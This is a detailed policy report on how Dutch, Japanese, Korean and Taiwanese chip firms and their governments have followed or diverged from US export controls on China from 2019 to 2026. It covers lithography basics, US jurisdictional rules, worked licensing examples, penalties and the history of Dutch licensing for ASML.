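# How Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese Chip Firms Have Followed or Resisted US Export Controls on China, 2019–2026

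## The five firms, their products and the US controls

Since 2019 the United States has tried to keep China from buying the most advanced computer chips and from learning to make its own. Its main tool is the export control, a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. But much of what China wants to buy comes from companies outside the United States. Chipmaking machines come largely from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, advanced memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and finished processors from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Four governments regulate these five firms, and each has its own export law and its own trade with China to protect.

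### From blank wafer to AI processor

Nvidia, an American company, designs AI processors for data centres but owns no chip factory. It sends each design to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs, and the foundry builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The process takes up to six months and hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025. For each layer, machines deposit a film of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical (photoresist), print the pattern with light, bake and develop the photoresist, and etch away the excess material. They also implant ions in some layers to tune their electrical properties. Then they remove the remaining photoresist and start the next layer.

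The printing step is lithography, and it is ASML's business. How small a pattern a machine can print follows from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus light. The factor k₁ reflects how far engineers have optimised the process, and in practice it rarely goes much below 0.3. The shortest wavelength that deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use is 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35, so the smallest feature is roughly 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with a smaller NA of 0.33, the same calculation gives about 12 nanometres.

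A plant without EUV can still make advanced chips with DUV immersion machines by printing a single layer in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning. This takes more masks (the blueprints that the light shines through) and more steps, and it spoils more chips. Because DUV immersion machines can do this, much of the argument between Washington and The Hague is about them. Plants that have EUV machines use them for the most intricate layers and print the rest with DUV.

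The industry sorts chips into nodes, which are generations of manufacturing named in nanometres, such as 16, 7 and 3. A smaller number means denser and usually faster chips, though it no longer measures any part of the chip.

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. It has competitors in DUV, including Nikon and Canon of Japan, but Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) calls it dominant there. China's own contender is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that domestic production meets only about 1 percent of China's lithography needs. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, sees no competitive threat from Chinese lithography makers and described their progress as insignificant, Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单*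 (2026) reported in October. Fouquet has an obvious interest in that view, but the CSIS estimate is consistent with it.

ASML has sold no EUV machines to Chinese customers and makes no chips in China, but it has offices, engineers and a large installed base of DUV machines there. In 2025, Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that ASML would build a "reuse and repair" centre in Beijing. Repair matters because about 95 percent of the systems ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use.

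Tokyo Electron sells machines for most of the steps before and after lithography. It is strongest in equipment that coats wafers with photoresist and later develops it, where it has few serious rivals. In deposition and etching it competes with two American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and increasingly with Chinese ones. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. It gives no test data, and it adds that Chinese suppliers would struggle to build enough machines to replace large numbers of Tokyo Electron's at once. Like ASML, Tokyo Electron has offices across China and hires engineers locally, some of whom work full time inside customers' plants.

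TSMC is a foundry that makes most of the world's leading AI processors, including Nvidia's. Samsung and Intel also run advanced foundries but have far fewer outside customers at the leading edge, and China's SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV. TSMC owns two plants in mainland China, an older one in Shanghai and one in Nanjing that makes chips down to the 16-nanometre node.

An AI processor is of little use without fast memory, because it has to fetch data constantly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, sit in HBM while the model runs. According to CSIS, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor typically determines how large a model can be and how many requests it can serve at once. The three big suppliers of HBM are SK Hynix, Samsung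 and the American firm Micron. The stacked chips are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, so CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, is the Chinese firm best placed to attempt HBM.

Both Korean firms have invested heavily in Chinese factories. Samsung makes NAND flash memory, which stores files, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and owns a NAND plant in Dalian that it bought from Intel.

Packaging, the last step, puts the processor and its HBM stacks onto a shared base with very dense wiring between them. The finished package is the AI processor that a data centre buys. TSMC does much of this work, and specialist assembly and test companies do some of the rest.

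### The US measures since 2019

Six measures matter most for the five firms.

- May 2019: BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group, and 68 of its affiliates on the US list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, with a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refuses applications unless there is a special reason to grant them.
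- May 2020: The rule described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* extended US authority to chips that foreign foundries make to Huawei's designs with certain US equipment.
- October 2022: With BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the United States went beyond named buyers and began to control advanced chips, and equipment for advanced plants, for China as a whole.
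- October 2023: BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) changed the chip thresholds, covered more types of equipment and gave foundries new duties to spot restricted designs.
- December 2024: BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) added controls on 24 types of equipment and on HBM, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
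- November 2026: BIS (2026) issued a rule against remote access, under which Chinese companies had been able to use advanced chips in other countries' data centres without importing them.

The October 2022 rule set the thresholds that matter most to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix as factory owners. It applies to plants in China that make logic chips (such as processors) with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less, or NAND flash with 128 layers or more. BIS set a presumption of denial for licences to supply Chinese-owned plants and said it would decide case by case for plants owned by multinationals. The three firms' plants in Nanjing, Xi'an and Wuxi all meet these thresholds, so they have depended on some form of US permission to keep bringing in American equipment.

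BIS wrote most of the later rules to close loopholes in earlier ones. In 2023 it added a limit on "performance density" to block redesigned chips that stayed just under the old threshold. It also required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, so that they could not buy the chips through foreign subsidiaries.

The November 2026 rule goes further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly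 760 of them. The rule also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted data-centre chip, which directly affects TSMC.

The listed controls did not tighten steadily. ChinaTalk reported before the November rule that the US had not substantively updated its chip and equipment controls since December 2024, and that the Trump administration had considered easing some of them. The November rule also deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Within four months of its issue, the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the scheme.

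### Compliance and alignment

In this report, compliance means obeying a rule that legally binds the firm. Alignment means that a firm's or government's restrictions have the same practical effect as the American ones, whether or not US law requires them.

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei to comply with US controls. Huawei designed its own chips and had foreign foundries make them. After May 2020, a foundry that used certain US equipment to make these chips needed a US licence to ship them to Huawei. The law firm Paul Hastings concluded that one purpose of the rule was to stop foreign foundries with US equipment from making Huawei's chips. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products* (2020) gives 14 September 2020 as the deadline for shipping chips already in production, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei at that point. Because US law applied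 to these sales, the episode is weak evidence of what TSMC or Taiwan would have chosen freely.

The Dutch licence requirement for DUV immersion machines can be an example of alignment with US controls. It is Dutch law, so ASML needs the licence regardless of US rules. In November 2025 the European Union added certain Dutch controls, including this one, to its common control list, which changed nothing for ASML because the machines already needed a Dutch licence. The requirement amounts to alignment only if the Dutch government refuses the sales that Washington would refuse. If it grants them, the Dutch control resembles the US one on paper but has a different effect.

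A firm can comply with every law that applies to it and still not be aligned with US controls. The main example is servicing, which covers maintenance, spare parts, software updates and engineers' visits for installed machines. ChinaTalk reported that ASML and Tokyo Electron were still allowed to service advanced tools in Chinese plants in 2026, while US rules barred Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, an American maker of inspection equipment, from doing so.

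### A test for whether the firms act as a bloc

Five questions can help judge whether these firms and governments form a bloc, which comparing the rules alone can't settle if alignment depends on their effects.

1. Coverage: do the restrictions apply to the same goods and the same buyers? A ban on selling a machine is worth less if the supplier may go on maintaining the ones it sold earlier. Buyers matter as much as goods. A countrywide control applies to every customer in China, whereas a control on named plants leaves the plant next door free to order.

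2. Timing: do they start together? A gap gives Chinese customers time to stockpile. BIS announced new controls on metrology and inspection tools, which measure chips and find their defects, on 2 December 2024. The Dutch government's own expansion to certain tools of this kind took effect on 15 January 2025, about six weeks later. Six weeks is short. Some gaps have been far longer.

3. Backfilling: when one supplier has to stop selling, do the others refrain from taking over the customer? This is hard to see from outside. A jump in a firm's Chinese sales could mean backfilling, or stockpiling, or simply demand for older kinds of chips, and ASML attributes its 2025 sales of non-EUV systems mainly to the last of these.

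4. Enforcement: does anyone check, and does anything happen to violators? Under a 2022 policy, BIS gives a foreign government 60 days to let its inspectors verify where goods ended up, then moves the company to a warning list, and after 60 more days can start moving it to the Entity List. Europe has no counterpart to BIS with powers across member states. BIS, for its part, has lost many of its experienced negotiators, according to CSIS.

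5. Durability: do the restrictions hold when China retaliates, or when Washington itself relents? An ally that has accepted losses in the Chinese market to match an American rule has less reason to do so again if the United States then trades that rule away.

Responses to the controls can differ between firms and between products within a firm. ASML, for example, may have responded differently to controls on EUV machines than to controls on spare parts for DUV machines.

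### Why AI policy depends on the answer

When BIS announced its December 2024 rules, it said one of their two main objectives was to slow China's development of advanced AI. More ambitious proposals would use the chip supply to cap the computing power anyone can gather for training AI, or to enforce an international agreement on it. All of these plans assume that policymakers can rely on the five firms and their governments together.

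The number of firms that would have to refuse together varies along the production chain. EUV lithography is a pure chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that their refusal can stop production, and ASML's refusal alone is enough. For HBM, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would all have to refuse, since a buyer needs only one of them. In etching and deposition, Japanese and American suppliers would have to hold back at the same time, and even that would fail if Chinese toolmakers could supply enough machines to fill the gap. DUV immersion falls between these cases. ASML and Nikon could stop new sales, but the machines already in Chinese plants will keep producing chips for as long as someone can find the parts and engineers to maintain them.

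## Working out which country's law covers a sale

A chipmaking machine that leaves the Netherlands for China may need a Dutch licence, an American one, both or neither. Knowing which tells us whether ASML is complying with US law or with its own government's when it turns a customer down, and who could let the sale go ahead. Seven questions settle the matter, in this order:

1. Does the item come from the United States?
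2. If not, does it contain more than the permitted share of controlled US parts?
3. Did its maker, or the maker of a part inside it, use US technology or equipment?
4. Is the buyer on the Entity List, or does its plant make advanced chips?
5. Will any American person or company help with the sale?
6. Does the exporting country have an exemption?
7. Does the exporting country require its own licence?

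The first three questions establish whether the United States claims authority over the item. If it does, BIS calls the item "subject to the EAR", after its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that status alone does not create a licence requirement. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

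### How US law reaches foreign goods

US-origin goods stay subject to the EAR wherever they go. A US-made Lam Research etcher that has spent ten years in a Korean plant is still subject to those rules if its owner wants to send it to China.

Under the de minimis rule, US law covers goods made outside the United States if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of their value. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries. The regulations, as reprinted by the trade-compliance website CustomsMobile, exclude parts that could go to the same destination without a licence. For example, if a $50 million machine has $15 million of American parts, but only $10 million worth would need a licence for China, it counts as 20 percent American and falls below the threshold.

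BIS can also set the share at zero, as it did for many chipmaking tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the main equipment rule of December 2024. For the most advanced tools going to China, a single US-origin chip inside the machine is enough to bring the sale under US export controls, unless the sale qualifies for the country exemption described below.

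The foreign direct product rule can apply even when an item has no American parts. It is really a family of rules, each of which pairs certain products with certain buyers or destinations. An item can meet the product half of the test in several ways:

- The item is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software, for example a tool that a foreign company builds from American designs.
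- It comes from a plant whose main equipment is the direct product of US technology. A chip from a Taiwanese factory that uses Applied Materials machines meets this condition.
- It contains something that came from such a plant. BIS added this route in December 2024, for chipmaking tools only.

The last route is very broad because every modern chipmaking tool contains chips. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are common enough in chip factories for companies to presume that any chip passed through at least one. An exporter must treat even one chip in a tool as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Packaging and testing also count as production, so a chip from a factory with no American machines could still qualify if it was tested on an American machine.

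Two of the direct product rules date from December 2024 and concern chipmaking equipment. One covers the most advanced tools when they go to any buyer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers a much wider range of tools, but only when they go to certain buyers, which BIS marks with a "footnote 5" on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts nine new and seven existing entries with this mark, so most of the 140 organisations that BIS listed that month did not get it.

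US rules restrict supplies to any Chinese "facility" that makes advanced chips, even if its owner is on no list. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, which would let a company order tools for an old production line next door to an advanced one. BIS therefore tells exporters to be suspicious if the two buildings connect, and to treat them as one facility unless they can show that the older one makes no advanced chips. By August 2026, BIS had also extended the zero share for the wider range of tools to unlisted Chinese plants that the exporter knows will use the tools to make advanced logic or DRAM.

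US law can also cover a sale because Americans are involved, even when the tool itself is outside US jurisdiction. US citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to help ship the most advanced tools to China, whoever the buyer is. In October 2022 this put American engineers' work for foreign toolmakers at risk. A year later BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in allied countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The limits now mainly affect American companies and Americans who work for Chinese ones.

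### The December 2024 exemption

The two equipment rules would have let Washington block much of what ASML and Tokyo Electron sell in China, but BIS included an exemption in the same document. Companies can ship most of the covered tools from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, without a US licence, provided that the exporter does not have its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. South Korea and Taiwan are not on the list. CustomsMobile's *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* shows that the list was still in the regulations in December 2025. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would end the exemption if allies do not match US controls.

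The 33 countries do not have to pass any test to be exempt, so calling this an exemption for countries with comparable controls is only partly right. BIS explained that their governments belong to multilateral export control groups and "have the authority to control" the equipment, but a government can have that authority without using it. The explanation also doesn't account for South Korea's absence, since South Korea belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that BIS gave as its example.

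The countrywide control also exempts tools from a country that is not on the list if that country has "equivalent" controls, meaning that it has the tool on its own control list and applies the same licence review policy. If Washington presumes denial, Seoul would have to presume denial as well. Tools from the Netherlands and Japan are exempt as long as those countries remain on the list.

BIS has previously tied such exemptions to the ally's own export controls. In the rules on Russia and Belarus that CustomsMobile reprints, the exempt countries had "committed to implementing substantially similar export controls". An earlier rule on some of ASML's older immersion scanners, which set the de minimis share at zero, stops applying once the exporting country puts the machine on its own control list. The 2024 list has no such condition, although a government that let its firms sell freely would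 presumably not stay on it for long.

The table shows how the December 2024 text treats a tool that a company ships to China from its home country.

| Shipped from | Most advanced tools, any buyer in China | Wider range of tools, footnote 5 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands or Japan | No US licence | No US licence |
| South Korea | US licence, unless Korean controls are equivalent | US licence for tools just below the most advanced, unless Korean controls are equivalent |
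| Taiwan | US licence, unless Taiwanese controls are equivalent | US licence for nearly all of them |

The exemption depends on where the shipment starts and who sends it. If Tokyo Electron shipped one of its most advanced tools to China from a warehouse in Taiwan, it would need a US licence unless Taiwan had equivalent controls. Samsung faces the same problem when it moves a used machine from Korea to its own plant in Xi'an, which is one reason its special US permissions for that plant matter so much.

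The exemption removes the licence requirement, but BIS still claims jurisdiction over the Dutch scanner, which remains subject to the EAR under the direct product rule. Washington could require ASML to get a licence just by taking the Netherlands off the list of exempt countries. The exemption gives the Dutch and Japanese governments more freedom than the Korean and Taiwanese governments have, but the United States can change the terms on its own.

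### An ASML immersion scanner for a Chinese foundry

In this example, the buyer makes 7-nanometre chips and has a footnote 5 designation. The first step is to classify the scanner. BIS calculates its resolution with the Rayleigh formula and sets k₁ at 0.25, lower than plants achieve in practice. For an immersion machine, this gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, which is below the 45-nanometre limit. A dry DUV machine has a numerical aperture of at most about 0.93, so its calculated resolution is at least about 52 nanometres and this control does not cover it.

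BIS then looks at overlay, or how accurately the machine lines up each new pattern with the one beneath it. Scanners with an error of 1.5 nanometres or less count among the most advanced tools, and those between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres fall into the wider range.

A new scanner from the more accurate group contains chips and is going to China, so it is subject to the EAR. But ASML ships it from the Netherlands, so the sale needs no US licence under the equipment rules and depends on Dutch law instead. The Dutch regulations, translated in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, require a licence for types of machine specified by their technology or performance, including immersion scanners of this kind. Only the Dutch government can grant that licence. BIS can lobby The Hague, but it receives no licence application that it could refuse.

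The details of the sale can change this result. If controlled American parts made up more than 25 percent of the scanner's value, ASML would need both licences, because the ordinary de minimis rule would apply and the exemption does not cover it. If ASML's Chinese subsidiary transferred one of the less accurate scanners to this foundry from another customer in China, the subsidiary would need a US licence even though its parent is Dutch.

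### A Tokyo Electron etcher for the same plant

The thresholds for etchers are based on how well the machine controls the process. One type of dry etcher belongs to the most advanced group if it has pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. For the wider range, the valves must switch in under 500 milliseconds and the holder must have at least ten elements.

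Both versions contain chips and are therefore subject to the EAR, but neither needs a US licence to leave Japan. If the etcher is on Japan's own control list, only the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) can approve the sale. If it isn't, and no broader Japanese rule on military use applies, Tokyo Electron can ship it without anyone's permission. Lam Research would need permission from BIS to sell a comparable machine from California.

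BIS anticipated the complaint in its licensing policy for footnote 5 buyers. It normally reviews an application case by case, instead of presuming denial, if an equivalent foreign tool is available without a US licence, though a buyer's Entity List entry can set a stricter policy. American and Korean toolmakers can therefore argue that they should be allowed to sell wherever Japanese or Dutch rivals can. A gap in an ally's controls can also weaken the American ones as a result.

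### An HBM stack from Korea

The exemption covers only chipmaking equipment, so it does not apply to HBM, which falls under the direct product rule for advanced computing. An HBM stack is controlled if its memory bandwidth density, the gigabytes per second it can move divided by its area in square millimetres, is above 2. A typical HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second and has an area of roughly 110 square millimetres, giving a density of about 7.4. In 2024 BIS stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

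SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM with American equipment, so they need a US licence to ship it to China. BIS presumes denial if the buyer is a Chinese company and presumes approval if it is, for example, a Korean or American firm's packaging plant in China. The licence requirement still applies if a Chinese buyer takes delivery in Malaysia, because a separate clause covers companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

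US law governs this sale, and only BIS can waive the US permit requirement. South Korea may also require a permit, but it cannot exempt SK Hynix from the US requirement. The same would be true of HBM from Japan, despite Japan's exemption for equipment.

BIS made one exception, which lets companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, including South Korea, sell stacks with a density below 3.3 without a licence. HBM3 is far too fast to qualify. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, the seller must send it straight to the packaging plant, and the finished product must stay below the thresholds for AI processors. In some cases the seller must also count the stacks that come back and report to BIS if more than 1 percent are missing and it can't explain why.

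When HBM is packaged with a processor, BIS applies the rule for processors instead of the one for HBM. A country could therefore, in principle, receive a permitted chip containing memory that it could not buy separately.

### A 7-nanometre chip from Taiwan for a Chinese designer

The same direct product rule covers processors, and TSMC's plants depend on American machines. What matters next is how powerful the chip is. BIS calculates total processing performance as:

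TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions, that a chip performs per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion multiply-and-adds per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, the threshold for the strictest category. A weaker data-centre chip can also fall into that category if its performance density is high enough. One with a TPP of 2,400 and 400 square millimetres of advanced circuitry has a performance density of 6, just over the threshold of 5.92.

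A phone processor will usually fall below 4,800, and the lower thresholds do not apply to chips not designed or marketed for data centres. But TSMC only manufactures the chip and may not know what its customer will do with it. BIS addressed this in January 2025 with its foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to Morrison Foerster, foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can prove otherwise in one of the permitted ways.

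The November 2026 rule closed some of those routes and had an immediate effect on shipments. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), citing the *Financial Times* and Reuters, reported that Samsung and TSMC had stopped some shipments to Chinese customers until they obtained US licences. The size of the stoppage is unknown. An industry source expected Washington to approve ordinary phone chips but thought the wait could badly disrupt production.

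So US law covers this sale too, and only BIS can license it. Taiwan's government can add its own restrictions, but it can't authorise an export that Washington forbids. If Huawei had designed the chip, the narrower 2020 direct product rule would also apply, regardless of the chip's processing power.

### The objection to US jurisdiction abroad

A Dutch company's sale of a Dutch machine to a Chinese customer raises the question of why US law should apply. International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do. It also lets a state regulate acts abroad in narrower cases, such as when they threaten its security. Critics of the direct product rule argue that goods have no nationality, and that a foreign company does not become American because one of its suppliers bought an American tool.

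European governments made this argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the measure violated international law. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver goods bound for the Soviet Union despite the US ban. The administration dropped the restrictions that November.

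The United States replies that the products depend on US technology. BIS argues that it already controls these tools when they come from the United States, and that it should be able to control them when a foreign company makes them with American technology or with a critical component that could not have been produced without that technology. It also argues that advanced chips help China modernise its military and develop weapons.

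The factual part of this argument is strong, because it would be very hard to run an advanced chip factory today without any American equipment. But the legal test does not measure dependence. One minor American chip inside a 150-tonne scanner satisfies it, even if the toolmaker could easily have bought a non-American one. The security argument seems to me the better basis for the rule, but it would justify controlling dangerous sales whether or not they involved an American tool.

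European law gives ASML little protection. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids European companies from obeying certain US laws, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it does not cover the Export Administration Regulations.

### What Washington can do to a firm that disobeys

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the civil fine for each violation can be up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $60 million machine, that means a fine of up to $120 million. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million each and prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals.

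In 2023 Seagate, an American-run maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million, the largest penalty under the Huawei rule, for selling Huawei more than seven million foreign-made drives without a licence. Its two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei when the rule came in, and Seagate had taken over that business, so BIS was in effect punishing backfilling.

Losing American supplies can hurt a company far more than a fine. In April 2018 BIS cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from US goods for breaking the terms of an earlier settlement. Within weeks, ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased. It got its supplies back in July, after agreeing to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. BIS can do much the same to a company by putting it on the Entity List.

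All five firms are exposed to this. ASML gets light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix need American machines, spare parts and software to keep their plants running, and Tokyo Electron buys American components.

A complete cutoff is still hard to imagine, because Nvidia would soon have no processors to sell if TSMC could not maintain its machines, and Intel cannot make its most advanced chips without ASML. Washington can threaten smaller measures that would do less harm to the US, such as fining a company, ordering one supplier by letter to stop shipping certain parts, or ending a special permission for a plant in China. It can also threaten to withdraw the exemption for the Netherlands and Japan.

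## ASML and Dutch export licensing

Since 2019 the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China in five steps, each after Washington had either asked for it or imposed a rule of its own. Some of these steps came long after Washington acted, and ASML kept shipping in the meantime.

### The EUV licence that lapsed in 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export one EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. ASML needed the licence because EUV machines were on the EU's control list, which follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. The licence expired in mid-2019, before ASML shipped the machine, and the government did not renew it. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the government blocked the sale at the last minute under heavy US pressure. It never announced a refusal, so no published decision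 gives its reasons.

The United States had no rule of its own that could block the sale. American officials had checked whether the de minimis rule applied to the machine, but found that US parts made up less than the required 25 percent of its value. The Netherlands stopped the sale even though it had no legal obligation to do so.

The decision left DUV machines alone. Chinese chipmakers bought those instead and used multiple patterning to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors.

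### The 2023 understanding and the licence rule

The US rules of October 2022 stopped American companies from equipping advanced Chinese plants, but ASML could still sell those plants its best immersion scanners. The Biden administration spent the next few months trying to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to close the gap, and on 27 January 2023 officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington, which they never published. The month before, Dutch MPs had asked about a newspaper report of a deal, and the Dutch government (2022) referred them to an earlier letter and a confidential technical briefing.

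On 8 March 2023 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the Netherlands would expand its export controls on semiconductor equipment through a new licence requirement. The Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023) gives the policy three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Schreinemacher mentioned talks with "international partners" but did not name them. According to Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*, the Dutch introduced the requirement under US pressure.

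The understanding is secret, so outsiders can't check whether the Dutch did everything they had promised, or whether the three governments deliberately left room for servicing. The United States does not seem to have got everything it wanted. Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, citing Reuters, reported that Washington was not satisfied with the Dutch rule when it came out.

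Schreinemacher would have preferred to add the machines to the Wassenaar list, but that requires consensus among members, including Russia. She instead used Article 9 of the EU's regulation on dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), which lets a member state control unlisted items on grounds of public security. The resulting 2023 rule took only a ministerial order. It shows that the Netherlands can control equipment that Wassenaar does not cover, although CSIS has argued that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot.

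The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence to export immersion scanners with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less, several kinds of deposition machine, and EUV pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off a mask. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), ASML said the scanners covered were the NXT:2000i and every later immersion model. The order applies to all destinations outside the EU and does not mention China.

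The Dutch controls took effect almost eleven months after the American rule. But TMTPost's *ASML* (2023) reported in September that the government had also licensed ASML to keep shipping these models to Chinese customers until the end of 2023. ASML expected to get practically no such licences after that. Chinese plants could therefore receive the machines for almost fifteen months after the October 2022 rules, and for nearly ten months after Schreinemacher announced the controls.

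Chinese chipmakers stockpiled machines before the new Dutch controls took effect. China's share of ASML's system sales, which exclude servicing, rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. Stockpiling explains only part of the increase. ASML also had a large backlog of Chinese orders, which it could fill when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries, and many of the machines were older models that no Dutch rule yet covered. ASML has not published how many of the newly controlled scanners it delivered in those months.

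The Dutch government then ended the grace period early for a few customers. On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had recently revoked part of a licence for shipping two of the newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, in 2023. These machines cost €80 million to €90 million each. DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the government acted under US pressure. The Dutch order allows the government to revoke a licence for false or incomplete information, broken conditions, or considerations of foreign and security policy, and nobody accused ASML of the first two. The licence was about to expire, so the revocation probably stopped only a few machines.

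### The older immersion scanners

On 17 October 2023 BIS extended its own licence requirement to the next models down, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, before the Dutch government did. The requirement covered sales to certain buyers of machines with any US content (a zero de minimis share). ASML understood that this would affect "a limited number of fabs in China" (*Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement*, 2023). Other Chinese plants could still buy both models without a licence from either government.

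Dutch MPs asked what the US licensing requirement meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to keep up with two licensing systems, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The Netherlands solved both problems by adopting the control itself. On 6 September 2024, a day after the US Commerce Department updated its own rules, the trade ministry published the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) in the Staatscourant. The regulation took effect the next day and extended Dutch controls to scanners with an overlay error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. That ended the American requirement, so ASML now applies to The Hague for these licences. ASML called this a "technical change" in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) and said it expected no effect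 on its finances.

The Dutch licensing requirement came almost eleven months after the BIS rule, but US licensing already applied for most of that time at the advanced plants the BIS rule covered. The change in licensing authority mattered more than the delay. The Dutch rule is formally broader, since it covers every buyer outside the EU while BIS had controlled sales only to certain plants, but the Dutch ministry can grant a licence that BIS would have refused.

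### Measuring and inspection equipment

On 15 January 2025, Reinette Klever, then the Dutch trade minister, announced controls on metrology and inspection tools to match those BIS had introduced in December 2024. The new licence requirement took effect only on 1 April, four months after the American announcement (*Klever*, 2025). Until then, ASML could sell most of these tools to China without a Dutch licence, and it usually needed no American one either because the US had exempted the Netherlands. No public figures show how many it shipped.

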